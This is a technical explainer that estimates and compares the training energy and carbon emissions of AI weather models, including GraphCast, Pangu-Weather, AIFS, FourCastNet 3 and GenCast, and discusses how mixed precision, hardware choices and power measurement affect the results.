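# The energy and carbon footprint of training large weather and climate AI models, and what mixed precision and compression save

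## Training a weather model and turning its electricity into emissions

An AI weather model is a neural network that forecasts the atmosphere from patterns in past weather, whereas a conventional model solves the equations of fluid motion and heat. A neural network is, in practice, a very long chain of multiplications and additions, and the numbers it multiplies by are its parameters. Training usually starts with random parameters and adjusts them on past data until the predictions are good. Inference is running the trained model to produce a forecast. Since 2022, companies and weather centres have built many such models, including Google's GraphCast and Huawei's Pangu-Weather, and several match or beat the best physics-based forecasts on standard scores.

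These models take far more computing to train than to produce a forecast. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs one called AIFS alongside its physics-based system, the IFS. Lang, Alexe and colleagues (2024), in *AIFS*, report that a ten-day forecast takes about two and a half minutes on a single graphics processor (GPU). Training the model took about a week on 64 GPUs, or some 10,750 GPU-hours, where a GPU-hour is one processor used for one hour. Training uses electricity, and generating that electricity usually emits carbon dioxide. Few developers have published measurements of the electricity used, so most of the known figures are estimated from processor counts, hours and rated power.

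### What goes in and what comes out

The input to a weather model is a snapshot of the atmosphere on a grid. AIFS takes two snapshots six hours apart and predicts the one six hours later. Each holds temperature, humidity, geopotential (in effect, the height of a pressure surface) and three components of wind at 13 levels of the atmosphere, plus eight quantities at or near the surface. Each snapshot therefore contains 86 maps of 542,080 points, or about 47 million numbers. For a longer forecast, the model takes its own output as the next input, a process forecasters call a rollout. A ten-day forecast takes 40 passes through the network.

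Nearly all of these models learn from ERA5, ECMWF's reanalysis, which is a gridded reconstruction of past weather. To make it, ECMWF reruns one fixed version of its forecasting system over past decades and corrects it with the observations of the time, which fills the gaps between weather stations, balloons and satellites. The version used in *On Neural Scaling Laws for Weather Emulation through Continual Training* (Subramanian, Nigmetov and colleagues, 2026) has about 350,000 hourly snapshots from 1979 to 2022. Each has 71 variables on a grid of 721 by 1,440 points, a quarter of a degree apart. At four bytes per number, the dataset is roughly 100 terabytes. Producing ERA5 also took a great deal of supercomputing, which estimates of training energy normally leave out.

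### One training step

A training step begins with the forward pass, in which the network receives a past snapshot and computes a prediction. The software then compares the prediction with the ERA5 data for the predicted hour and reduces the difference to one number, usually the average squared error over the globe. In the backward pass, it works back through the network layer by layer to calculate how a small change in each parameter would change the error. It then adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. In the first phase of training AIFS, Lang and colleagues ran 260,000 of these steps, with 16 examples in each.

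The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. *TESSERA v2* (2026), a paper on Earth-observation models, derives this ratio in an appendix. In a layer with *n* parameters, the forward pass uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition, for a total of 2*n* floating-point operations (FLOPs) per piece of input. The backward pass needs two calculations of that size, one to carry the error back to the previous layer and one to find the correction for each of the layer's parameters. These add 4*n* FLOPs, so the two passes together take 6*n*, three times the forward pass alone.

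Memory limits can raise the factor. The backward pass needs the intermediate results of the forward pass, and in high-resolution weather models those results take up more memory than the parameters. Lang and colleagues saved memory by discarding many of these results and recomputing them during the backward pass. This can add as much as one extra forward pass, which brings the factor closer to four.

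### What raises the cost

Resolution affects the amount of computation most directly. Halving the grid spacing in both directions quadruples the number of points. The network that Subramanian and colleagues trained divides the map into small square patches and applies the same parameters to each, so four times the points means four times the patches and about four times the arithmetic. The memory for intermediate results grows in the same proportion. Designers can avoid some of this increase. AIFS maps its 542,080 grid points onto an internal grid of 40,320 before the main part of the computation. Its outer grid also thins out towards the poles, so it has about half as many points as a regular longitude-latitude grid of similar resolution.

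Adding variables requires comparatively little extra arithmetic. Subramanian and colleagues stack them like the colour channels of a photograph, and only the first and last layers handle them separately. But the volume of data to store, read and feed to the processors grows in proportion to the number of variables, and a model that predicts more variables may also need wider layers.

A model trained only on single six-hour steps has never processed its own slightly wrong output, and its errors build up over a long forecast. Developers therefore add a second phase, called multi-step training, in which the model forecasts several steps in a row and is trained on the errors at all of them. Lang and colleagues gradually increased the number of steps to 12, or 72 hours, and ran the backward pass through all of them. An update at that length takes about 12 times as much computation as a single-step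 update.

How much this adds to the total depends on how long the second phase lasts. *Learning to Advect* (2026) trained its model, PARADIS, with 260,000 single-step updates and only 6,000 multi-step updates. The multi-step updates were about 2% of all updates but took about a seventh of the GPU time (0.05 of 0.35 GPU-years). Each took roughly seven times as much GPU time as a single-step update, consistent with the phase's average chain length of seven steps. By contrast, 68% of the 12.4 million forward passes used to train the weather model in *Controllable Probabilistic Forecasting with Stochastic Decomposition Layers* (2025) fell in phases with chains of two to sixteen steps.

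*(Sparse) Attention to the Details* (2026) runs the whole chain forward during training but backpropagates the error through only the last step. If a backward pass takes as much compute as two forward passes, training on a 12-step chain takes the equivalent of 14 forward passes, compared with 36 when the error goes back through every step. Memory use also stays constant as the chain gets longer.

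### Number formats

The energy each operation uses depends on how many bits the processor uses for a number. A floating-point number has a sign, an exponent that sets its range, and a fraction that sets how many digits it can hold. Four formats are common in weather models. The last column of the table shows what a typical sea-level pressure, 101,325 pascals, becomes in each format.

| Format | Bits | Decimal digits | Range at full precision | 101,325 becomes |
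|---|---|---|---|---|
| fp32 | 32 | about 7 | 10⁻³⁸ to 3 × 10³⁸ | 101,325 |
| TF32 | 32 in memory, 19 in multiplication | about 3 | as fp32 | 101,312 |
| fp16 | 16 | about 3 | 0.00006 to 65,504 | too large to store |
| bf16 | 16 | about 2 | as fp32 | 101,376 |

Training in fp16 causes trouble mainly because the format rounds some very small gradients from the backward pass to zero. This rarely happens with bf16, although bf16 has about one fewer decimal digit of precision. Large raw values, such as pressure, are less of a problem because developers rescale each variable before training so that its values are close to zero.

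Mixed-precision training does most of the arithmetic in a short number format and keeps the sensitive parts in fp32. This speeds up the arithmetic and reduces the amount of data moved. *Energy-Aware Earth System Science* (Colfescu, Bracco and colleagues, 2026) reports that moving a unit of data across a chip, or off it, takes ten to a hundred times as much energy as an arithmetic operation. Using 16-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones halves the data moved, but TF32 brings no such reduction because the data stay at 32 bits in memory. Quantisation converts a trained model's numbers to a shorter format, so it comes too late to save training energy.

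### Two formulas

Turning a training run into kilowatt-hours takes four numbers:

**energy = devices × average power per device × hours × PUE**

A data centre's power usage effectiveness (PUE) is its total energy use divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. A PUE of 1.5 means that cooling, power conversion and other overheads add 50% to the equipment's energy use. *Green Algorithms* (Lannelongue, Grealey and Inouye, 2020) gives a world average of 1.67 for 2019 and 1.10 for Google's data centres. *How to estimate carbon footprint when training deep learning models?* (Bouza Heguerte, Bugeau and Lannelongue, 2023) uses an average of 1.55 for 2022. Total energy is estimated by multiplying the equipment's energy use by PUE, so a percentage error in the equipment's power causes the same percentage error in the total.

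The second formula turns energy into emissions:

**emissions = energy × carbon intensity + a share of embodied carbon**

Carbon intensity is the number of grams of CO2-equivalent emitted per kilowatt-hour of electricity, with other greenhouse gases counted by their warming effect. It varies widely between countries. Lannelongue and colleagues list 19 grams for Switzerland and 880 for Australia for 2020. It also changes from day to day. Bouza Heguerte and colleagues give 64 grams for France on 5 March 2023 and 137 on 29 March, while northern Sweden stayed near 15. An annual national average can therefore be far from the actual intensity during a week-long run.

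Embodied carbon covers making, transporting and disposing of the hardware. *A Checklist to assess the energy and carbon impacts of ML/AI applications* (Dainelli, Mozaffari and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method of allocating it, which divides a machine's embodied total by its working life, then assigns each project a share based on the time and the fraction of the machine it used. The totals are uncertain. Nvidia's figure, cited by Colfescu and colleagues, is 1,312 kg for a board with eight H100 processors, or 164 kg per processor. *Life-Cycle Emissions of AI Hardware* (2025) lists figures from 386 to 1,101 kg for five Google accelerators. The gap comes from different accounting boundaries, meaning what each figure includes and leaves out. The Google figures run from mining the raw materials to recycling and include the manufacture of the server, while Nvidia's covers the manufacture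 of the board, so the gap is weak evidence of which hardware is cleaner.

To illustrate the formulas with invented numbers, suppose a team trains a model on 40 GPUs for 250 hours. Each GPU, together with its share of the rest of the server, draws 0.8 kW on average, and the data centre has a PUE of 1.25.

energy = 40 × 0.8 kW × 250 h × 1.25 = 10,000 kWh

The local grid emits 400 grams per kilowatt-hour, so the run's 10,000 kilowatt-hours produce 4,000 kg of emissions. If each GPU and its share of the server have embodied emissions of 200 kg and a working life of 40,000 hours, using 40 GPUs for 250 hours adds 40 × 200 × 250 / 40,000 = 50 kg, for a total of 4,050 kg.

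Suppose the team moves the same run to a grid that emits 40 grams per kWh. The run still uses 10,000 kWh, but its electricity now accounts for only 400 kg of emissions. The hardware still accounts for 50 kg, so the total falls by 89% to 450 kg. The hardware's share rises from about 1% to 11%, so embodied carbon matters more as grids get cleaner.

### Where the power figure comes from

Device counts and hours are usually easy to find. Average power is the weak spot, and there are several ways of getting it.

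The easiest power figure to find is a chip's rated power, or thermal design power (TDP), which is the most heat it should give off under sustained heavy work. Energy calculated from device count, hours and rated power is reconstructed energy, as opposed to energy read from a meter or sensor. The server that holds the chips has its own, separate rating. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty in AI Training* (Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) compared ratings with measured power on servers that each held eight H100s. Nvidia rates such a server at 10.2 kW. Across nine training runs of language and image models, the highest average was 7.79 kW, or 76% of the rating, and the lowest was 4.6 kW, in a run whose GPUs were busy only 36% of the time. A deliberate stress test reached only 8.4 kW.

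The server's rated power is too high an estimate, while the chips' rated power tends to be too low because it leaves out the ordinary processors, memory and fans. Eight H100s at 700 watts each make 5.6 kW, which is 28% below the busiest run that Newkirk and colleagues analysed. In their estimates for weather models, Colfescu and colleagues assume that a chip draws 70% of its rated power, count nothing else, and call the results lower bounds. On these H100 servers that method would give 3.9 kW, which is below every run that Newkirk and colleagues analysed and about half the true figure for the busiest one. The servers weren't training weather models, and other hardware will differ, but an estimate based on chip ratings alone could plausibly leave out half of the electricity.

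A better source is the power sensor built into the GPU, which software can read while the job runs. Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023), in *Part-time Power Measurements*, checked more than 70 Nvidia GPUs and found sensor errors of about 5%. They also found that on the A100 and H100, which are used for much recent AI training, the sensor measures power during only a quarter of the running time, so it can miss quick swings. One short program appeared to draw anything from 80 to 200 watts. This should matter less for a long and steady run. GPU sensors also don't measure the power used by the rest of the server.

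A meter at the plug measures the whole machine's electricity use. *Ground-Truthing AI Energy Consumption* (Fischer, 2025) compared a plug-in meter with two common estimating tools while running 50 image and language models on a workstation. The tool that assumes constant power gave estimates that were too high for small models and too low for large ones. The tool that reads the machine's sensors always gave estimates that were too low. Errors reached 40%. These were inference runs on one desktop machine, so the exact percentages won't transfer to a supercomputer, but the reason for the shortfall surely does, because software can't measure some parts of the machine.

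Whole-facility metering also measures the electricity used for cooling and power conversion, so it doesn't require an assumed PUE. But a supercomputer runs many jobs at once, so analysts have to decide how much of the facility's electricity to attribute to each.

### Time, energy and emissions

Developers nearly always report how much faster a method is, because time is easier to measure than energy use. A shorter run doesn't guarantee a proportional cut in energy, and emissions also depend on how the grid's electricity is generated. Changing the invented run above in three ways shows how much the savings in time, energy and emissions can differ.

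| Version of the run | Hours | Energy (kWh) | Emissions (kg CO2e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 250 | 10,000 | 4,050 |
| Same run, cleaner grid | 250 | 10,000 | 450 |
| Faster arithmetic, with power up from 0.8 to 1.0 kW | 125 | 6,250 | 2,525 |
| Twice as many GPUs, imperfectly shared work | 150 | 12,000 | 4,860 |

In the third row, the run takes half the time but saves only 37.5% of the energy, because busier chips draw more power. Measurements are needed to show whether real mixed-precision training behaves this way. The energy saving could exceed the time saving if the shorter format cuts data traffic enough to lower power draw as well.

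The last row matters most for claims about large machines. Doubling the processors rarely halves the running time, because they have to exchange data and wait for one another, and they draw power while they wait. Lannelongue and colleagues examined a real particle-physics simulation run on 1 to 60 processor cores. Up to 15 cores, adding more cut both the running time and the emissions. Going from 15 to 60 cores halved the running time but doubled the emissions, from 238 to 481 grams.

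## GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and their successors: training energy estimated from published hours

In October 2026, Colfescu and colleagues found no measured energy figure for any of the leading weather models and estimated the training energy of three from published processor counts and training times. Their estimates were about 2,900 kWh for Google DeepMind's GraphCast, 62,000 kWh for Huawei's Pangu-Weather and 37 kWh for a model that Ryan Keisler published in 2022.

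### The arithmetic behind the three totals

Their method is the energy formula without the PUE term:

**energy = processors × rated power × 0.7 × hours**

The 0.7 factor, which Colfescu and colleagues call "utilisation", refers to power, not to the rate of arithmetic. Their supplement lists the rated powers they used to estimate the energy of a forecast: 192 watts for Google's TPU v4 chip, 300 for Nvidia's V100 and 400 for the A100. The same powers reproduce the training totals.

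Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2022), in *GraphCast*, give a training time of roughly four weeks, or 672 hours, on 32 TPU v4 devices.

32 × 0.192 kW × 0.7 × 672 h = 2,890 kWh

Pangu-Weather consists of four networks, one each for forecasts 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours ahead. Using the longest possible step at each point reduces the number of steps and therefore the build-up of errors, but Huawei had to train all four networks. Each took 16 days, or 384 hours, on 192 V100 GPUs.

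192 × 0.3 kW × 0.7 × 384 h = 15,483 kWh per network, or 61,931 kWh for all four

The preprint, *Pangu-Weather* (2022), gives around 15 days per network, which would bring the total down to 58,000 kWh.

Keisler trained on one A100 for 5.5 days, or 132 hours.

1 × 0.4 kW × 0.7 × 132 h = 37 kWh

The 400-watt figure assumes a particular version of the A100, which Keisler may not have used. Colfescu and colleagues note that the 250-watt version would cut the energy estimate by 38%, to about 23 kWh. Either way, Pangu-Weather took well over a thousand times as much energy to train as Keisler's model, which uses a much coarser one-degree grid.

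### Other models with published hours

Several other developers have released enough information for the same calculation. The five estimates below are new and use the same formula and factor of 0.7. They don't come from Colfescu and colleagues or the developers.

Microsoft's Aurora learns from a mix of weather and climate datasets before its developers adapt it to particular tasks. Mozaffari, Duarte and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of AI in Weather and Climate Information*, list its training as 2.5 weeks (420 hours) on 32 A100s, which gives 32 × 0.4 × 0.7 × 420 = 3,763 kWh. This figure covers only pretraining and excludes the later adaptation to air pollution, ocean waves and finer weather grids.

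Training ECMWF's AIFS for a week on 64 A100s used an estimated 64 × 0.4 × 0.7 × 168 = 3,011 kWh. Lang and colleagues trained it in mixed precision, so this total already reflects any savings from that. ECMWF later built AIFS-CRPS, a version that produces an ensemble, or a set of different possible forecasts. According to Mozaffari and colleagues, it trained for four days on 64 H100s at low resolution, then seven days on 128 H100s at high resolution. With an H100's rated power of 700 watts and the same 0.7 multiplier, the two phases used an estimated total of 13,548 kWh.

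FourCastNet 3 is also an ensemble model, built mainly at Nvidia. Bonev, Kurth and colleagues (2025), in *FourCastNet 3*, describe three stages of training:

- 1,024 H100s for 78 hours: 39,137 kWh
- 512 A100s for 15 hours: 2,150 kWh
- 256 H100s for 8 hours: 1,004 kWh

The three stages total 42,291 kWh, 93% of it from the first. Mozaffari and colleagues mistakenly list all three as H100 runs, which would add about 1,600 kWh, or 4%, to the total.

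Training energy is harder to estimate for GenCast, another Google DeepMind model. It is a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from a corrupted weather map and then makes a forecast by starting with pure noise and removing it in repeated passes. *GenCast* (2023) reports a little over 3.5 days of training for a first stage and just under 1.5 days for a second, each on 32 "TPUv5 instances". Colfescu and colleagues left the model out of their training totals because they didn't consider its published training figures usable. They also found no published power for the TPU v5, so they used the TPU v4's 192 watts to estimate the energy of GenCast's forecasts. At that power per instance, five days of training would use about 737 kWh.

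That is probably too low. *Efficient probabilistic weather forecasting at quarter-degree resolution* (Choi and Hong, 2026) converts the training of several models into V100-days, using ratios from earlier papers for how much faster newer chips are. Its figures imply about 960 V100-days for GenCast, which trained on 32 TPU v5 instances for five days, or 160 instance-days. Each instance therefore counts as about six V100s. The same conversion counts Nvidia's H200, which is rated at 700 watts, as five V100s. If a TPU v5 instance draws as much power as an H200, GenCast's training took about 1,900 kWh.

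The table gives all eight totals and the emissions they would cause on two grids. The low-carbon grid emits 20 grams per kilowatt-hour, close to the Swiss figure for 2020. The average grid emits 430 grams, calculated from the International Energy Agency's estimates for the world's data centres of 180 million tonnes of CO2 a year and about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024.

| Model | Processors | Processor-hours | Energy (kWh) | kg CO2, low-carbon grid | kg CO2, average grid |
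|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keisler (2022) | 1 A100 | 132 | 37 | 0.7 | 16 |
| GenCast | 32 TPU v5 | 3,840 | 520 to 1,900 | 10 to 38 | 220 to 810 |
| GraphCast | 32 TPU v4 | 21,504 | 2,900 | 58 | 1,200 |
| AIFS | 64 A100 | 10,752 | 3,000 | 60 | 1,300 |
| Aurora (pretraining) | 32 A100 | 13,440 | 3,800 | 75 | 1,600 |
| AIFS-CRPS | 64, then 128 H100 | 27,648 | 13,500 | 270 | 5,800 |
| FourCastNet 3 | up to 1,024 H100; 512 A100 | 89,600 | 42,000 | 850 | 18,000 |
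| Pangu-Weather | 192 V100 | 294,912 | 62,000 | 1,200 | 27,000 |

The emissions columns show what each run would have emitted on such grids, not its actual emissions. They also exclude embodied carbon, which would add about 300 kg to FourCastNet 3's 850 kg on the low-carbon grid, based on Nvidia's figure of 164 kg per H100 spread over a five-year working life. The table omits some well-known models, including FengWu, FuXi and NeuralGCM, for which Mozaffari and colleagues found no reported training compute.

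### How far off the totals could be

Colfescu and colleagues give a range of 0.6 to 0.8 for the power factor in their forecast estimates. Using that range for training would change every total by up to 14% in either direction, so GraphCast would fall between 2,500 and 3,300 kWh. The real uncertainty is much larger, because the formula leaves out the rest of the server, the network and the cooling.

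FourCastNet 3's first stage is a good test case because it ran on H100s, the chips in the servers that Newkirk and colleagues measured. Their training runs work out at 575 to 974 watts per chip, including the rest of the server, whereas the formula assumes 490 watts. The next table shows the energy used by the first stage, which took 79,872 H100-hours, at several power levels and at PUE values of 1.0 (no overhead), 1.10 (Google's data centres) and 1.55 (the average for 2022).

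| Average power per H100 | PUE 1.0 | PUE 1.10 | PUE 1.55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 420 W (factor 0.6, chip only) | 34,000 kWh | 37,000 kWh | 52,000 kWh |
| 490 W (factor 0.7, chip only) | 39,000 kWh | 43,000 kWh | 61,000 kWh |
| 560 W (factor 0.8, chip only) | 45,000 kWh | 49,000 kWh | 69,000 kWh |
| 575 W (lowest measured server run) | 46,000 kWh | 51,000 kWh | 71,000 kWh |
| 974 W (highest measured server run) | 78,000 kWh | 86,000 kWh | 121,000 kWh |

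The highest value is about three times the central estimate and the lowest is only 14% below it, so the estimate could be too low by much more than it could be too high. A weather model that spends more time waiting for data might draw less power than the measured runs. But because the reconstruction leaves out cooling, the model would have to draw much less for the true figure to be as low as the reconstructed one.

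GraphCast's PUE is less uncertain than most because Cloud TPUs run in Google's own data centres. A PUE of 1.10 raises the training energy estimate from 2,890 kWh to about 3,200 kWh. The power drawn by the host servers is unknown.

With errors of this size, GraphCast, AIFS and Aurora are too close together to rank. FourCastNet 3 and Pangu-Weather are only a factor of 1.5 apart, so a difference in their servers or cooling could reverse the order. The conclusion that Pangu-Weather used more energy than GraphCast is safer. Even if GraphCast's true figure were three times the estimate and Pangu-Weather's estimate were exactly right, Pangu-Weather would still have used seven times as much.

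Published hours usually cover only the final training run, so energy estimates based on them leave out earlier runs. Colfescu and colleagues note that their GraphCast figure excludes earlier development. GenCast's developers first trained on data up to 2017 and tested their choices on 2018 data, then froze the design and retrained with 2018 included, so the model was trained at least twice, not counting any discarded designs. Changing the assumed power per processor cannot correct for this, because the missing quantity is the number of processor-hours.

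### Why parameter count is a poor guide

Parameter count, the usual measure of an AI model's size, is a poor guide to the energy used to train weather models. GraphCast has 36.7 million parameters. *LaDCast* (2025) describes a diffusion model with 1.6 billion, 44 times as many, which trained in 5.3 H100-days. The same formula gives about 62 kWh for that training, roughly a fiftieth of GraphCast's energy.

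The gap arises because GraphCast applies its parameters at many more positions than LaDCast does. GraphCast applies its encoder and decoder across a grid of 1,038,240 points, and its 16 middle layers to a mesh of 40,962 points and the links between them. LaDCast starts from a grid of 29,040 points, 36 times fewer, and compresses the maps further before passing them to the diffusion model. LaDCast also had no multi-step training. The comparison somewhat overstates LaDCast's advantage, since the H100 is a newer and more efficient chip than the TPU v4, and the 5.3 days don't include training the separate compression network. Neither is likely to account for a factor of nearly fifty.

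GenCast's two training stages are a cleaner test, because the parameters stayed the same while the grid changed. The first stage ran 2 million updates on a one-degree grid in about 3.5 days, or 0.15 seconds per update. The second ran 64,000 updates on a quarter-degree grid in about 1.5 days, or 2 seconds per update. Both used 32 examples per update and the same number of processors. The finer grid had 16 times as many points, so each update took about 13 times as long. GenCast took little compute for a quarter-degree model because it did 97% of its updates on the coarse grid.

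The number of examples matters just as much. AIFS made about 4.2 million forward passes through the network in its first phase. FourCastNet 3 had 208,320 updates of 16 examples, but it made 16 different forecasts for each example because its training score is calculated over the whole ensemble. That comes to 53 million passes, 13 times as many as AIFS, and its total energy use was 14 times as high. The two ratios are close partly by luck, since the networks and chips differ, but the extra ensemble members clearly account for much of FourCastNet 3's energy use.

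Memory limits also add to the energy used in training. One copy of FourCastNet 3 doesn't fit on an 80-gigabyte GPU, so Bonev and colleagues split each copy across 4 GPUs in the first stage and 16 in the last, which increases the data that the GPUs have to exchange. Data loading can also limit training speed. Aurora's training examples are so large that its processors usually waited for data, so a smaller network would not always have shortened training.

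Newer chips also use less energy for the same training. Choi and Hong count one H200 as equal to five V100s, but its rated power is only 2.3 times as high, so the same training would take a bit less than half the energy. Pangu-Weather's 62,000 kWh would fall to about 29,000 kWh with no change to the model, assuming the speed ratio holds for its network. Part of the difference in training energy between Pangu-Weather and later models therefore comes from hardware.

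### More energy does not reliably buy better forecasts

GraphCast beat Pangu-Weather on 99.2% of the 252 measures that Pangu-Weather's developers had reported, according to Lam and colleagues, with about a twentieth of the reconstructed training energy. Lam and colleagues built GraphCast, so an outside comparison is welcome. Colfescu and colleagues took scores from WeatherBench 2, a public benchmark, for the height of the 500-hectopascal pressure surface five days ahead, a standard test of large-scale weather patterns. They compared each model's mean squared error with the error from simply forecasting the average for the time of year. Converted back from their skill score, the results are:

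| Model | Error as a share of the seasonal average's error | Training energy (kWh) |
|---|---|---|
| Keisler (2022) | 18% | 37 |
| Pangu-Weather | 13% | 62,000 |
| GraphCast | 11% | 2,900 |
| GenCast | 10% | 520 to 1,900 |

ECMWF's physics-based forecast has 14% on the same test. The model that took the most energy to train ranks third of the four, and the best one probably took less energy to train than GraphCast. GenCast's result is a little better because it is the average of 50 forecasts, which smooths out errors.

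Ensemble models with similar accuracy also differ widely in training energy. Bonev and colleagues describe the accuracy of Nvidia's FourCastNet 3 as nearly the same as GenCast's, but by these estimates its training took between 20 and 80 times as much energy. Choi and Hong also find that FourCastNet 3 cost more to train than GenCast, and their own model, ASTRA, matches GenCast's skill at 9.8% of the training cost. FourCastNet 3 does produce forecasts much faster, because it makes each forecast step in one pass where GenCast needs 39. An organisation that runs very large ensembles might reasonably accept the extra training energy in exchange for that speed.

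Using more training energy can still be worthwhile. Keisler's model used by far the least training energy of the four and is also the least accurate. A test of pressure patterns five kilometres up can also miss the benefits of a finer grid. When ECMWF moved AIFS from one degree to a quarter of a degree, scores in the upper air barely changed, but Lang and colleagues found large improvements in temperature and wind near the ground. The extra energy may therefore be more worthwhile for a user who needs surface wind than for one who follows large-scale patterns. However, the comparisons do show that training energy and parameter count are not reliable signs of quality across different designs.

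### How large these amounts are

Climate modelling offers the closest comparison. Colfescu and colleagues collected measured energy for 13 of the models in CMIP6, an international comparison of climate models, and found a median of 89 kWh per simulated year. GraphCast's training energy would run the median model for about 32 simulated years, and Pangu-Weather's for about 700. CMIP6's standard historical simulation covers 1850 to 2014, so one run on the median model takes about 14,700 kWh, five times GraphCast's training energy. A global model with a grid of about a kilometre uses an estimated 10,300 kWh per simulated year, and Pangu-Weather's training energy would run it for six years.

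Large language models take far more energy to train than these weather models. Meta reported 30.8 million H100-hours for Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024 and one of the largest language models with published training hours. The formula with the factor of 0.7 gives 15 million kWh, about 240 times Pangu-Weather's total and nearly 120 times the total for all eight weather models in the first table. The largest language models of 2026 have probably taken more energy.

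The world's data centres used 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or about 13,000 kWh every second. At that rate, they would use the estimated combined training energy of all eight weather models in ten seconds, or in half a minute if the true figures are three times the estimates.

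## Jigsaw and FourCastNet: training energy read from power sensors

Researchers at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology in Germany have measured the training energy of two less prominent weather models. In *Jigsaw*, Kieckhefen, Götz and colleagues (2025) built a model called WeatherMixer and recorded 579 kWh for whichever of three full training runs used the least energy. In *Energy Consumption in Parallel Neural Network Training*, Huber, Kieckhefen and colleagues (2025) retrained FourCastNet, a 2022 forerunner of FourCastNet 3. Its main training phase took 116 to 195 kWh on 4 to 64 GPUs. Both teams used the institute's HoreKa supercomputer, which has four GPUs in each server.

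### How Jigsaw divides a model and its data

Training on several GPUs usually relies on data parallelism, in which every GPU holds a full copy of the model and processes different examples. After each step, the GPUs average their corrections to the parameters. This stops working when the model and a single example no longer fit in one GPU's memory. Tensor parallelism instead divides the parameters among GPUs, but in its common form every GPU still loads the whole example. That suits language models, whose examples are small, but the weather examples in Kieckhefen (2026), *jigsaw*, take up 400 megabytes each.

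Jigsaw splits both the model's parameters and each training example across GPUs. With two GPUs, each gets half the variables and half the parameters. With four, each gets half the variables for half the globe, and a quarter of the parameters. Each GPU reads only its own part of the data from storage.

The difficulty is that every output of a layer depends on all of its inputs, including those on the other GPU. For two GPUs, call the two halves of the input X₁ and X₂ and the four blocks of parameters W₁₁, W₁₂, W₂₁ and W₂₂. The two halves of the output are:

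Y₁ = X₁W₁₁ + X₂W₂₁

Y₂ = X₁W₁₂ + X₂W₂₂

GPU 1 stores X₁, W₁₁ and W₁₂. It first computes X₁W₁₂, which is part of GPU 2's half of the output, and sends it to GPU 2. During the transfer, it computes X₁W₁₁. It then adds X₂W₂₁, which GPU 2 has computed and sent in the same way, to get Y₁. The GPUs spend little time waiting as long as the multiplications take longer than the transfers.

WeatherMixer suits this scheme because it consists almost entirely of large matrix multiplications. Its layers alternate between combining information across locations and across variables.

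### The energy of three WeatherMixer runs

Kieckhefen and colleagues trained the same one-billion-parameter network three times on eight A100s. Each run made 100 passes through six-hourly, quarter-degree ERA5 data for 1979 to 2017. The runs differed in how many GPUs shared one copy of the model. The last column below, average power per GPU, is energy divided by GPU-hours.

| Run | GPU-hours | Energy (kWh) | kg CO2e | kW per GPU |
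|---|---|---|---|---|
| One GPU per copy | 1,380 | 579 | 232 | 0.42 |
| Two GPUs per copy | 1,510 | 643 | 257 | 0.43 |
| Four GPUs per copy | 2,066 | 855 | 342 | 0.41 |
| Scaling experiments | 1,060 | 445 | 178 | 0.42 |
| Total | 6,016 | 2,522 | 1,009 | 0.42 |

Kieckhefen and colleagues give a total of 2,000 kWh for the three training runs and the scaling experiments, but their figures add up to 2,522 kWh. The three training runs alone used 2,077 kWh, so the quoted total probably leaves out the scaling experiments.

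The readings come from sensors built into HoreKa's servers. These cover the GPUs, ordinary processors, memory and network cards, take 100 readings a second and have a guaranteed accuracy of 97%. They don't cover cooling, which enters only through HoreKa's PUE of 1.05. For the cheapest run, the conversion to emissions is:

579 kWh × 1.05 × 0.381 kg per kWh = 232 kg CO2e

The energy in this calculation is measured, but the carbon intensity is a German national average from a report on the years up to 2020, and the calculation excludes embodied carbon. The table also seems to omit the multi-step training that followed the single-step phase, because its GPU-hours almost exactly match 100 passes of single-step training alone.

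Sharing each copy of the model between two GPUs took 11% more energy than giving each GPU its own copy, and sharing it among four took 48% more. The two-GPU version had forecast errors 2 to 9% lower on the main variables. Kieckhefen and colleagues think this is because the model was updated more often. With eight GPUs and two per copy, each update uses four examples instead of eight, so the model gets twice as many updates from the same data. Dividing the model doesn't itself make it more accurate, so if they're right, a team could get much of the gain without dividing it, by using smaller batches on fewer GPUs.

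### A fourfold speed-up on hardware that allows eight

All three training runs used TF32, which shortens numbers only inside multiplications. *Jigsaw* calls this mixed precision, though it involves no 16-bit numbers. In separate tests, Kieckhefen and colleagues trained models of different sizes in fp32 and in TF32 and measured the arithmetic rate as a share of the A100's theoretical peak. The largest model that fits on one GPU reached 81% of peak in fp32 and 43% in TF32.

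TF32 is faster but runs at a lower percentage of its peak because that peak is higher. The A100 can do at most 19.5 trillion operations a second in fp32 and 156 trillion in TF32.

| Format | Peak (trillion FLOPs per second) | Utilisation | Achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| fp32 | 19.5 | 81% | 15.8 |
| TF32 | 156 | 43% | 67.1 |

TF32 training was therefore about 4.2 times as fast, on a chip that could in theory run it eight times as fast.

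The GPU falls short of its full TF32 speed mostly because it waits for data. For each example, the model needs about 16 trillion operations in the forward pass and twice that in the backward pass, or 48 trillion in all. At the achieved fp32 rate, that takes three seconds, which is long enough for the server to fetch and prepare the next example. At the full TF32 rate it would take 0.3 seconds, but loading takes longer than that, so the GPU waits and each example takes about 0.7 seconds.

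A larger model would do more arithmetic per example and keep the GPU busier, but in TF32 the GPU ran out of memory before the model was large enough. In fp32, arithmetic already limited training speed at 240 million parameters. Some of the gap may also come from operations other than matrix multiplication, which TF32 doesn't speed up.

Kieckhefen and colleagues conclude that even shorter number formats wouldn't make this training any faster. That is convincing as long as the input data stay at 32 bits. Storing the data in 16 bits would halve the amount to load, which could speed up training where loading is the bottleneck. Jigsaw instead has each GPU load only part of every example. With small models, which are limited entirely by loading, this gave a higher arithmetic rate per GPU than not splitting the model.

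The energy saved by TF32 is less clear, because the 445 kWh for scaling experiments covers both formats. Those experiments averaged 0.42 kW per GPU, about the same as the training runs that used only TF32. This is weak evidence that GPUs draw similar power in either format. If they do, TF32 also cut the energy per operation by a factor of about four.

### FourCastNet on 4 to 64 GPUs

Huber and colleagues studied how adding GPUs to finish training sooner affects energy use. They trained FourCastNet on ERA5 data for 1979 to 2015, with 20 variables on a quarter-degree grid. The main phase made 80 passes through the data, training the model to predict one six-hour step, and a second phase made 50 passes, training it on two steps in a row. They calculated energy use by adding up readings for the GPUs, CPUs and memory, taken once a second.

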